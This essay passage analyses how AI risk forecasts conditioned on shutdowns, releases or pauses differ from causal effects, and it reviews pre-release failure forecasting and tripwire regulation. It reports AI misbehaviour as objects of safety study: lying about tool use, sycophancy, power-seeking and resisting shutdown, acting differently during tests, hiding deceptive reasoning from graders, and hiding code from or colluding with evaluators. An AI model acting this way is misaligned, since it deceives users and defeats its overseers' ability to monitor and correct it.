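| Extinction forecast if No | not reported | about 10% |

Only five experts answered this question, so one unusual answer could have changed their average a lot. The superforecasters' multiplier is also hard to interpret. A single forecaster who thinks an event 38% likely can't consistently give a multiplier above 2.6, because the weighted average of their conditional forecasts would exceed their overall forecast. At 2.4, they would have to think that nearly all the risk disappears if the event doesn't happen. But the group's figures average different people's answers, so they don't have to be consistent with each other. In a later survey covering four questions at once, the superforecasters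 put the risk at 0.3 times its usual level if none of the four events happened, including a power-seeking shutdown.

#### Danger and the ability to respond

A shutdown would show that at least one AI system had sought power, which is a reason to raise the extinction forecast, but also that someone had noticed and acted, which is a reason to lower it. Whether the forecast should rise or fall overall depends on which of these is more surprising.

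The table below shows one set of beliefs that would produce roughly the experts' answers.

| Kind of world | Share of worlds | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI seeks power and developers shut it down | 54% | 24% |
| AI seeks power and nobody shuts it down | 9% | 50% |
| AI does not seek power | 37% | 0% |

The overall chance of extinction is about 17%. It is 24% given a shutdown and 10% given none, so learning of a shutdown raises the estimated risk, even though responding halves the risk in worlds where AI seeks power. If the first two shares are swapped, so that developers usually fail to act, the overall chance rises to 29%. The chance given a shutdown is still 24%, so learning of one now lowers the estimate.

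A shutdown policy can lower the risk of extinction even if experts forecast a higher risk conditional on shutdown. Suppose governments required developers to shut down every power-seeking system, and this worked as well in careless worlds as in others. With the shares in the table, 63% of worlds would then have a 24% chance of extinction, and the overall chance would fall from about 17% to 15%. Someone who read the experts' conditional forecasts as causal would conclude that shutdowns raise the risk by 7 percentage points, and might oppose a policy that lowers it by 2.

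A No is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that AI never sought power, that nobody noticed when it did, or that developers noticed and kept a profitable system running. The experts' lower forecast after a No suggests that they thought the first possibility much more likely than the others, or that they expected slow progress in AI to be the usual reason for a No.

#### What the wording settles

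McCaslin and colleagues were looking for warning signs, so the conditional reading suits their purpose. They say the links between events could be causal but did not need to be, and that they did not ask about causes in the interviews. They measure a question's value by how much each possible answer would change someone's forecast, weighted by how likely that answer is. This makes it fairly clear that their numbers are not estimates of what a shutdown would achieve.

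We can learn much less from the question about how well people respond, because it resolves Yes if developers try to disable a system, even if they fail. Both a laboratory that deletes an experimental model after it opens a bank account and a company that tries but fails to stop a model from copying itself across the internet would count. The first case would be mildly reassuring and the second alarming, but respondents had to give one forecast covering both.

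Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* uses nearly the same text and has shown a 66% chance of Yes, with few traders. Despite the title, its rules also count failed attempts, but credible sources must report the attempt. A company quietly deleting a dangerous model would not count towards a Yes, so the outcome depends on how open companies are, as well as on how dangerous their systems are and how cautious the companies are.

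Another question in the study removes much of this ambiguity by specifying that the world's response failed. The question is whether, by 2050, AI will kill more than a million people without anyone intending it, after which an expert panel judges that the response barely reduced the chance of a repeat. The superforecasters thought this 6% likely, but assuming it happened multiplied their extinction forecasts by 23 on average. Comparing this result with the shutdown question can't show how much the failed response mattered, because a million deaths would be alarming however people responded, and one respondent's extreme answer strongly influenced the results.

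The experts and superforecasters sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same condition. When asked to assume that no AI system with broadly human abilities had passed tests of safety and alignment by 2070, the experts raised their extinction forecasts to 1.5 times their usual level, while the superforecasters lowered theirs to 0.8 times. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have taken the lack of a safe system as a sign that nobody had built such a powerful system. Both answers could be correct given each group's other beliefs, but an average of the two would be meaningless.

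Conditional forecasts were also difficult to make. Respondents' first answers often broke the rules of probability, for example by rating extinction together with some earlier event as more likely than extinction overall. The survey software prompted them to correct such answers, but it could not detect when a forecaster imagined only a successful shutdown and the question also allowed a failed one.

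Splitting the shutdown question would separate evidence that AI is dangerous from evidence that people can control it. Forecasters could first estimate the chance that a widely used AI system seeks power in a way that causes serious damage. They could then estimate the chance of extinction if developers regain control within a month, and the chance if they do not. The difference between the two extinction forecasts would still not be purely the effect of regaining control, because systems that people can stop within a month are probably weaker than those they can't.

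## Forecasting failures of language models before release

A company that has trained a language model can run it thousands of times before release and measure how often it fails, whereas the experts in those surveys had to imagine systems nobody had built. But a safety test usually contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while the most popular models answer billions a day, so a failure too rare to appear in the test may happen often after release. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have each published a method for predicting such failures.

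### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A language model can answer the same query differently each time. It might refuse a request for poison-gas instructions 9,999 times and comply on the next attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the query produces a given bad output. A developer who measures this probability for every test query can learn how close the model came to failing, even if it never failed.

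Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest that a developer should expect among n queries. For large n, Jones and colleagues assume that

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants estimated from the ten highest probabilities in the test. The assumption draws on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples.

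Under this formula, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log Q by the same fraction. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives estimates of one in a million for Q(100) and one in 10,000 for Q(1,000). In base-10 logarithms, −log Q falls from 6 to 4, so each further tenfold increase should multiply it by two thirds.

| Number of queries | −log Q | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|---|
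| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

Errors grow as the forecast extends to more queries. If Q(1,000) were about a third as high, at one in 32,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be less than a fifth as high, at one in 340.

A model can also be dangerous even if no single query is likely to produce the bad output. If 100,000 queries each have an independent one in 100,000 chance of producing it, there is a 63% chance that at least one does.

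To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which are the versions before training to act as assistants.

The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the test queries. When the researchers used 900 test queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Most of the probabilities were tiny because the researchers usually measured the chance of one exact sentence to save computing time, so the average error was under two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the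 simpler method. This is an advantage because a forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence.

A smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer containing a key term, such as an ingredient, as a failure. The average error was 17 percentage points. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off, with an average error of 5 points. That error rose to 14 points on questions where no instructions in the test had made the model prefer the bad option.

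These simulated deployments had no real users. The test queries and the later queries came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when it fails.

### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that uses conversations people have already had with an older model. The researchers cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. A third model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about having used a tool. After release, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

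The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers scored forecasts for the last three models. They made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts in retrospect, and fixed the final GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. In the 13 cases where the rate of banned content changed by at least half, replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12. OpenAI's existing test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted it in 7.

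The method did less well against the simple rule of assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It beat that rule in 11 of 20 categories and was no better on average. But it beat it in 8 of the 11 categories where the misbehavior rate changed by at least half, and those are the changes a developer most needs to know about.

| Misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast | Observed |
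|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting a calculation as a web search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Supporting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Stating made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. The worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had searched for something. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as forecast. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live service. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect set-up. They suspect the main cause was a difference in how they generated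 the replies, and they have since corrected it.

Replaying conversations also makes it harder for a model to behave well only during tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to pick out the tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of the examples in each group of traditional tests.

A good match between the forecast and observed rates could be misleading, because the same grader produces both. For some kinds of deception, the grader relies on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that this model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning. If a model conceals its deception equally well before and after release, both rates will be too low and the forecast will seem accurate.

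### Where the bad forecasts go

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compare a forecast with real use only "if the model is released". A developer that gets an unfavorable forecast may repair, restrict or withhold the model, so the comparisons come mainly from models that the developer judged fit to release. Neither paper lists this among its limitations. The method of Jones and colleagues is less exposed to this problem because a developer can check it against more queries without releasing the model.

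Selection was probably weak in OpenAI's study because the final GPT-5.4 forecasts came too late to affect the launch, although all the models had passed the company's other checks. OpenAI says it has already used the method to inform repairs and deployment decisions, and selection will become stronger as it does so more often.

Suppose developers train 100 models. Half give 10 bad replies per 100,000 and half give 100. A test forecasts the correct rate for 80% of the models in each half and the other rate for the rest. The developers release only the models with a forecast of 10.

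| | Actual rate 10 | Actual rate 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast 10, released | 40 | 10 |
| Forecast 100, withheld | 10 | 40 |

Across all 100 models, the average forecast and the average rate are both 55, so the test has no overall bias. But the 50 released models average 28 bad replies, nearly three times their forecast, and every visible error is an underestimate. Selection therefore makes this test look worse than it is. It also hides how reliable the alarms are, because the public record would be the same if all 50 withheld models had been harmless.

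The large errors for GPT-5.4 were also all underestimates, but the researchers found a technical cause for most of them, so the pattern isn't evidence of this effect.

Repairs also make some forecasts impossible to test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against hacking and unauthorised actions. Anyone who had forecast harm from the earlier version would have no outcome to compare the forecast with. Scoring it against the repaired model would make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

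#### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. It did so largely because the model could, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. The company gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work.

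Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview from general release. The company considered the model its best-aligned so far, so its main concern was how people would use it, not how often it would misbehave unprompted. Withholding the model meant that nobody could check a forecast of the damage from a general release.

Less than three months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against misuse, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports. Fable 5's record cannot replace the missing one, because Fable 5 is a different model and its safeguards are meant to prevent the harm that the forecast would have been about.

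The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, counts only one earlier model that its developer at first withheld from the public entirely, OpenAI's GPT-2, and says that it turned out to be harmless. One case is too few to show how often warnings about unreleased models are wrong. Companies probably repair or drop versions before release much more often, but outsiders seldom hear about it.

### Hundreds of millions of users in days

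A company can also discover a fault only after launch. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. OpenAI had not caught the problem before launch and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The Decoder (2025) reported the next day that free users had the earlier version back.

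OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even with a fast response of three days, an update could reach a very large number of them. Waymo, by contrast, took years to drive its first 300 million miles, which gave officials many chances to intervene.

The choice of milestone can therefore determine whether a forecast about a chatbot counts. Suppose forecasters had predicted the harm from the GPT-4o update on the condition that it reached 100 million users. The update could have reached that many users before OpenAI withdrew it, and the forecast would then have counted. If the condition had been six months in use, the forecast would have been void because OpenAI withdrew the update sooner than that.

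Flattery is easy to notice because it shows in a single reply. Emotional dependence might take months to develop, and a service can reach a very large number of users within days, before any dependence appears.

In the earlier example of 100 AI systems, suppose the milestone is a number of users, and the forecast counts every death among them, including those discovered later. Of the 50 unsafe systems, 25 have faults that show within days, and developers stop 20 of these in time. The other 25 do harm that takes months to recognise, and all of them reach the milestone. With 30 unsafe systems reaching the milestone, the conditional forecast rises from 5 to 8.75 deaths per system, while the interventional forecast stays at 11. The two forecasts are closer only because developers now stop fewer of the unsafe systems.

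Small forecast errors also matter when a model has many users. If 500 million people each received ten replies a week, the forecast rate of emotional reliance for GPT-5.4 would mean about 530,000 such replies a week, and the observed rate would mean 1.6 million. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, but behaviour just below that limit could still occur about 25,000 times a week. Nobody knows how many of these replies would hurt someone.

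Jones and colleagues suggest that a developer could track the highest elicitation probability among live queries and forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. The developer might then restrict the model before the first serious failure. This would help with dangerous answers that a grader can recognise at once, but not with harm that builds up in users over months.

### Keeping score for withheld models

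A complete record would start with a dated forecast for every version that a developer seriously considers releasing. It would also include what the developer then did and why, since withholding a model for lack of computing power is little evidence of whether a safety forecast was accurate. When a developer fixes a model, the record would keep the old forecast and add a new one.

OpenAI's study shows why the dates and versions of forecasts matter. The researchers publicly registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, just before its release, and replaced them on 20 April after improving the method. The second set beat OpenAI's existing test in 8 of 9 categories. The researchers then found a mistake in their calculation of the existing test's forecasts, and correcting it reduced the count to 6 of 9. Because they had registered both sets and reported the corrections, readers can see how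 much each change affected the result.

A developer could keep testing a model that it has withheld, just as Ford tested every feature in its prediction markets. This would test the developer's forecasts, which logging them alone doesn't do. With the method of Jones and colleagues, the developer would forecast the model's failures from 1,000 queries and then run 100,000 more, though none would come from real users.

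A restricted release can provide some real users before a model is released to the public. Anthropic had expanded its programme for Mythos-class models from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 by June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. A programme of that size is large enough to test forecasts of fairly common faults. In 100,000 replies, the forecast for GPT-5.4's calculator hacking would imply about 2 cases and the observed rate about 35, so the error would be obvious. But it would take about 2 million replies to produce ten cases of a fault that occurs once in 200,000 replies.

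The forecast would have to cover the same restricted group, because security specialists use a model differently from the public. The specialists' conversations would reveal little about emotional reliance.

A company can also use its own staff as a test group. OpenAI replayed about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so another model imitated the responses of the software tools. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues don't report whether it did. Publishing the observed rates would show whether forecasts of worse behavior come true, which a regulator would need to know before using them to trigger action.

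Outside auditors could check some of this work. The same researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private data. But auditors would still need access to the withheld model, which only its developer can give them.

Statistical weighting can use surviving investment funds to represent closed ones. Applying it to withheld models would require released models that closely resemble them, and there may be none for a model as unusual as Mythos Preview. Anthropic withheld that model because of what attackers might do with it, and a programme that admits only trusted defenders can't show how much damage attackers would have done.

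## A forecast conditional on a pause in AI training

Forecasters can also ask how much harm AI will do if a government halts its development. In August 2026, Tom Liptay of the forecasting company FutureSearch imagined being a senior policymaker deciding whether to support a pause on training the most advanced AI models. He asked Claude Opus 5, one of Anthropic's language models, how likely it was that an event caused mainly by AI would do more than $1 billion of damage. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* reports that Opus 5's estimate was 62% if the United States passed a legislative pause before the end of 2026, and 8% if it did not.

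In Opus 5's forecast, a disaster is nearly eight times as likely given a pause, but its written reasoning does not include the claim that a pause would raise the risk. It gave the pause only a 1.5% chance because the president and Congress opposed restricting AI. Only a severe shock could change their minds within weeks, and one that severe would probably come with heavy damage. The shock is a confounder because it makes both the pause and the damage more likely.

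Liptay considers this a well-reasoned answer to the wrong question, because the policymaker wants to know what the pause would do.

People imagine pauses in much the same way. At a 2023 workshop that Metaculus ran with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, one group of experts and forecasters had to explain how the world might halt AI development. In their scenario, terrorists use a language model to blackmail politicians in five countries, and the scandal leads governments to agree on a pause.

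### A pause that helps

An invented example shows that Opus 5's numbers are compatible with a pause that reduces harm. Suppose a shock has a 5.05% chance of happening. Without a pause, the chance of more than $1 billion in damage is 85% if there is a shock and 5% if there isn't. A pause cuts each of these risks by a fifth, to 68% and 4%. Congress passes a pause in 27% of cases with a shock and 0.15% of cases without one.

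Out of 100,000 possible futures, 5,050 have a shock and 94,950 are calm. They divide as follows.

| | Futures | Futures with over $1 billion of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Shock, then a pause | 1,364 | 927 |
| Calm, with a pause | 142 | 6 |
| Shock, no pause | 3,686 | 3,133 |
| Calm, no pause | 94,808 | 4,740 |

Congress passes a pause in 1,506 futures (1.5%), and damage follows in 933 of those (62%). Of the 98,494 futures without a pause, 7,873 (8%) have damage. All three percentages match Opus 5's.

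If someone imposed a pause in every future, damage would follow in 68% of the 5,050 shock cases and 4% of the 94,950 calm ones, or about 7,230 futures in total. If nobody ever imposed one, the total would be about 9,040. The interventional forecasts are therefore 7.2% with a pause and 9.0% without. The conditional forecast is 54 percentage points higher with a pause than without, even though imposing a pause reduces the risk, because a shock precedes nine in ten pauses but occurs in only about one in 27 futures without a pause.

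Opus 5's numbers are equally consistent with a pause that has no effect on damage. Suppose a shock has a 4.8% chance, and Congress passes such a pause after 22% of shocks and in 0.45% of calm periods. The conditional forecasts are again 62% and 8%.

The three numbers barely constrain the effect of a pause. The 62% applies only to the 1.5% of futures in which Congress acts. Opus 5's answers don't cover what a pause would do in the other 98.5%, so the risk under an imposed pause could be anywhere from 0.9% to 99.4%. The risk without a pause must lie in a much narrower range, between 7.9% and 9.4%, because nearly all futures already have no pause.

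Selection therefore tends to make both kinds of forecast favour continued deployment. It makes deployment look less harmful than it is and, because pauses tend to happen in dangerous times, makes pausing look more harmful than it is.

### Rewording the question

Liptay draws on dynomight's essay on prediction markets and causation, which lists several partial remedies besides making decisions at random. Congress is unlikely to decide on a pause at random.

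One partial remedy is to count only damage that occurs after the pause. FutureSearch's description of the question does not require this, so a single billion-dollar disaster could both provoke the law pausing training and count as the damage. Even with this fix, the disaster would still be a confounder, because a world that has just had one AI disaster is probably more likely to have another.

Forecasters could also give separate answers for futures with and without a shock. In the first example, they would say that after a shock the probability is 68% with a pause and 85% without one, and that with no shock it is 4% with a pause and 5% without one. Both pairs correctly show that the pause helps. But the question writer would have to define a shock, and if Congress reacts mainly to the worst shocks, comparing futures that have one would still give a biased result. Separating futures by something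 the pause itself changes, such as how fast AI improves in 2027, would hide part of the pause's effect.

A third remedy, which dynomight credits to Hanson, is to count only cases where the vote is nearly tied, because chance largely decides those. A pause bill would rarely come close to passing in calm times, so this forecast would mostly measure the effect of a pause after a shock. A law that passed by one vote might also be easier to repeal or ignore than one with broad support.

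### FutureSearch's decision forecasts

FutureSearch's remedy is to ask an AI forecaster directly for the effect of a choice. It calls the result a decision forecast. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that an AI forecaster, unlike a trader, has no bet to win, so users can ask it for the causal answer even though there is no sure way to grade that answer.

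According to FutureSearch, four things must hold before such a forecast can be read causally:

- A specific person is deciding. With a committee, the forecaster starts to think about what could have brought its members to agree.
- The decider supplies the context, so that the forecaster knows what they know.
- The decision is soon. Otherwise the forecaster has to imagine what might happen before it.
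- The decision is hard to undo. If a rejected law is likely to pass next month, the forecasts for passing and rejecting it will be too similar.

Liptay bases the list on years of seeing conditional forecasts fail, not on a theory. The second and third requirements serve much the same purpose as Hanson's advice on insiders and timing in decision markets.

The short prompt tells the AI to imagine being "in the room with the decision maker", with a decision coming soon and a chance to influence it. The AI must forecast the outcome under each option as a separate hypothetical and count all the consequences, including how other people respond. FutureSearch's *Decision*, the product's documentation, adds that the forecast should never rely on what a choice would reveal about the world.

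Grants meet the requirements well. A grant is normally evidence that a project is good, because donors don't fund projects they expect to fail. Under the prompt, the forecaster is supposed to ignore that evidence and consider only what the money would do.

### Testing the requirements

| | A grant | A US pause on AI training | Continued deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One funder | Congress and the president | The company, regulators and courts |
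| Who has the context | The funder, from the application | Many people, some with secret information | Mostly the company |
| When | This funding round | Any time before a deadline | Again and again for years |
| Whether it can be undone | Hardly ever | By repeal, or by passing the law later | At any time |

The pause fails all four tests, and FutureSearch says it did not fix this example. FutureSearch has published no causal forecast to compare with the 62% and 8%.

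Liptay's policymaker controls only whether to back the pause. A decision forecast could cover that choice, but the effect would be too small for any forecaster to detect reliably. Suppose the policymaker's support raised the chance of a pause from 1.5% to 1.6%. Even if every additional pause followed a shock, when a pause does the most good, the risk of damage in the first example would fall by less than 0.02 percentage points.

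A forecaster could instead suppose that Congress votes tomorrow and that everyone knows the same facts, so the vote would reveal little. In the example, the correct forecasts before any shock would be 7.2% with a pause and 9.0% without one. After a shock, they would be 68% with a pause and 85% without one. The question would also have to specify how long the pause lasts, because a law that Congress repeals in a month would probably do little.

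Continued deployment meets the requirements no better. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take down Claude Fable. In *World modeling the US vs Anthropic standoff on Claude Fable* (2026), a developer of FutureSearch's forecaster tried to predict what would follow. The developer needed 33 forecasts to cover the government's possible motives and both sides' next moves, and still grouped many different settlements together as "compromise". The developer recommends using AI for conditional forecasts only when the condition concerns the present or a choice the person asking can make right away, which rules out a deployment milestone that is years away.

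A forecast made with the standard prompt also differs from a forecast of deployment regardless of harm, because the forecaster is told to let the rest of the world respond realistically. Regulators in the forecast can therefore still stop a dangerous system. In the earlier example of 100 AI systems, the correct forecast for launching one would be 4.2 deaths, not 11.

But users can replace the standard assumptions with their own. They could tell the forecaster to assume that nobody stops the system before the milestone, whatever it does, and that this is no evidence of how safe it is. The correct answer would then be 11. Unlike random approvals, this would not require anyone to release a dangerous system, but nobody could ever check the answer against a result.

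### Evidence that the method works

FutureSearch describes its forecaster as validated, and its record on ordinary questions is good. FutureSearch (2026) reports an average error score of 0.116 on 2,386 questions with known answers, compared with 0.120 for Claude Opus 5 working alone. Lower is better, and the lead is small but statistically clear. The forecaster also finished ahead of the third-placed human in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a live tournament. These results show that it is good at predicting what will happen, but they don't test whether it can predict what a choice would change. Opus 5 did nearly as well on the same questions and still gave the misleading answer about the pause.

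FutureSearch has also checked whether its decision forecasts are consistent. For *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later*, it forecast the 2029 earnings per share of eight large companies if the board kept the chief executive and if it decided to replace them. It ran all the forecasts twice. In 15 of the 16 comparisons, replacing the chief executive lowered the median forecast. For seven of the eight companies, the estimated effect changed by less than 30 cents a share between runs.

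Consistency is necessary but doesn't rule out bias. Boards often dismiss chief executives when a company is in trouble, so a forecaster that treated dismissal as a sign of trouble would also predict lower earnings every time. FutureSearch's *Fire the CEO*, which used named successors, provides some evidence against this explanation because some replacements raised the forecast share price. FutureSearch attributes the difference in results to the later study's assumption that the board dismisses the chief executive first and searches for a successor afterwards.

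FutureSearch also compared the forecasts with plain ones that did not mention a decision. The plain forecasts should have been close to those for keeping the chief executive, but for Intuit, Adobe and Tesla the two differed by more than the estimated effect of a dismissal. FutureSearch notes that these differences are small compared with the overall uncertainty about earnings, but so are the estimated effects. Forecasting both options together may still give a more reliable difference than these separate runs suggest.

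A more direct test would be to ask the same forecaster for both a conditional forecast and a decision forecast of the same outcome. If the prompt works, the two should differ when there is a strong confounder and match when there is none. The pause would be a good first case, since Opus 5's explanation already identifies the confounder.

FutureSearch's main application has no results yet either. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* covers 18 AI safety proposals at three levels of funding. For example, it gives the campaign group ControlAI a 39% chance of signing up 250 parliamentarians by the end of 2028 with no grant from the donor, and 70% with $1 million. Anthropic's Claude Code, given the same prompt, put the first figure at 55%. The 2028 result will help show which forecaster was closer for the amount the donor actually gives, but it won't show what would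 have happened with a different amount.

Randomised trials avoid this problem because researchers observe both options. FutureSearch could forecast the results for each group in many trials before publication, then score the predicted differences between groups. Active Site's trial of novices in the laboratory would have been suitable. Good scores would be evidence that an AI can forecast the effects of choices, though mostly of choices much smaller and more familiar than a national pause on AI training.

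## A proposal to regulate AI by forecasts conditional on deployment

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes that forecasts should decide when a pause in AI development starts and ends. A government agency or its contractor would build a group of AI forecasters, called evaluators, with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI laboratory. Each evaluator would separately estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming that the laboratory carries on with its plans. These forecasts would serve as a tripwire, which is a forecast or test result that triggers regulatory action when it passes a set level.

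The action would normally be to pause development of the most advanced models while people audited the laboratory. Work could restart once the forecast chance of disaster given a restart had fallen for a fixed period. Abaluck leaves the trigger level to later work, but says that a 10% chance of human extinction within a year would require immediate action.

Laboratories have the best information about their own models, but they would suffer only part of the harm from a disaster. Abaluck therefore wants outsiders to run the evaluators, on isolated computers that release only probabilities and sealed explanations. Without these restrictions, Anthropic, for example, might learn OpenAI's code through an evaluator built on Claude. The evaluators would come from several developers, and laboratories would not know which ones, making it harder for a laboratory's own model to collude with the evaluators.

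Abaluck estimates that the best language models of 2025 and 2026 forecast about as well as the median member of the public and less well than superforecasters. He would add superforecasters' predictions until the models caught up. FutureSearch's good results on ordinary questions suggest that the models may be close to doing so. The harder problem is that a regulator might misinterpret an evaluator's forecast of disaster.

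### The contract on GPT-7

Abaluck wants each forecast to be as precise as a contract on a prediction market. His worked example is about GPT-7, a future OpenAI model.

| Part of the contract | Terms |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives outside developers general access to GPT-7 before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
| Outcome | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people, anywhere in the world |
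| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| Causal role | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially |

The safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous biology requests, checking the identity of customers who make high-risk ones, and giving different users different levels of access.

This contract avoids the main problem with the Waymo market because its condition is met on the day of release, so the forecast would still count if OpenAI withdrew GPT-7 a month later. The causal clause would also exclude attacks that had nothing to do with GPT-7, even if rival models had made biological attacks more common.

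The evaluators' general condition, that research continues as planned, is less precise. Suppose an evaluator forecasts a disaster within 12 months, the disaster happens in month five, and the government halts research. Research did not continue for the full 12 months, so on a strict reading the forecast is void even though it was right. The condition should require research to continue only until the deadline or the disaster, whichever comes first.

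### Forecasts or demonstrated capabilities

In earlier schemes, developers act only after a test result. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its research, and other developers pause related work. They study the capability and add safeguards before anyone resumes. Abaluck also cites Holden Karnofsky's 2024 proposal for if-then commitments, which tie safeguards to the capabilities a model has reached.

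Abaluck objects to waiting because the capabilities that developers test may be a poor guide to danger, and a dangerous change may come first in a capability that nobody measures. He is especially concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A laboratory could reach that point before releasing anything.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) partly disagree in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They advise basing security policy mainly on demonstrated capabilities, and testing models before release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. They are also wary of automatic tripwires, because AI systems have already passed professional exams and other thresholds that would once have seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy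 dramatically.

The same report recommends building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how AI progress would change under different investment or diplomatic policies. It argues that officials can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a given action would change that chance. But they can't tell from an ordinary conditional forecast either, as Opus 5's answer about a pause showed, so they need an interventional forecast.

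Tests have one clear advantage over forecasts because a laboratory can run them on a model it never releases. A forecast of harm after deployment can give an earlier warning, but nobody can check it unless the model is deployed.

### Why a laboratory might skip the safeguards

The right forecast for GPT-7 depends on why OpenAI would release it without the extra safeguards. The forecast should be low if tests had shown that the model was little help to a terrorist, and high if the company had become careless.

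Suppose a laboratory is equally likely to be careful or careless by 2028. The numbers are invented.

| | Chance that its model is dangerous | Chance of disaster if a dangerous model has no safeguards | Overall risk without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful laboratory | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Careless laboratory | 20% | 10% | 2% |

In the interventional forecast, the risk would be 1.25% if someone forced the laboratory to release its model without safeguards, whatever the tests showed.

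Now suppose that both kinds of laboratory skip the safeguards only after a reassuring test, which clears every safe model and one in ten dangerous ones. The conditional forecast is then about 0.14%. If careful laboratories instead always add the safeguards and careless ones never do, the forecast is 2%. The correct conditional forecast can therefore be far below or well above the interventional one, even though the models are equally dangerous in both cases.

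Giving forecasters inside access to the laboratory would reduce this problem, as insider trading can in a decision market, but only after the laboratory has run its tests. Even then, code and research notes may not explain executives' decisions.

Laboratories might also hide what they know. Abaluck proposes penalties for this, from fines to criminal charges, and regular audits of what the evaluators receive. Advanced models might hide code themselves, and he doubts that anyone could entirely prevent this. The systems that passed the tripwire would therefore include both safe ones and ones whose dangers were well hidden.

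### Warnings that nobody can check

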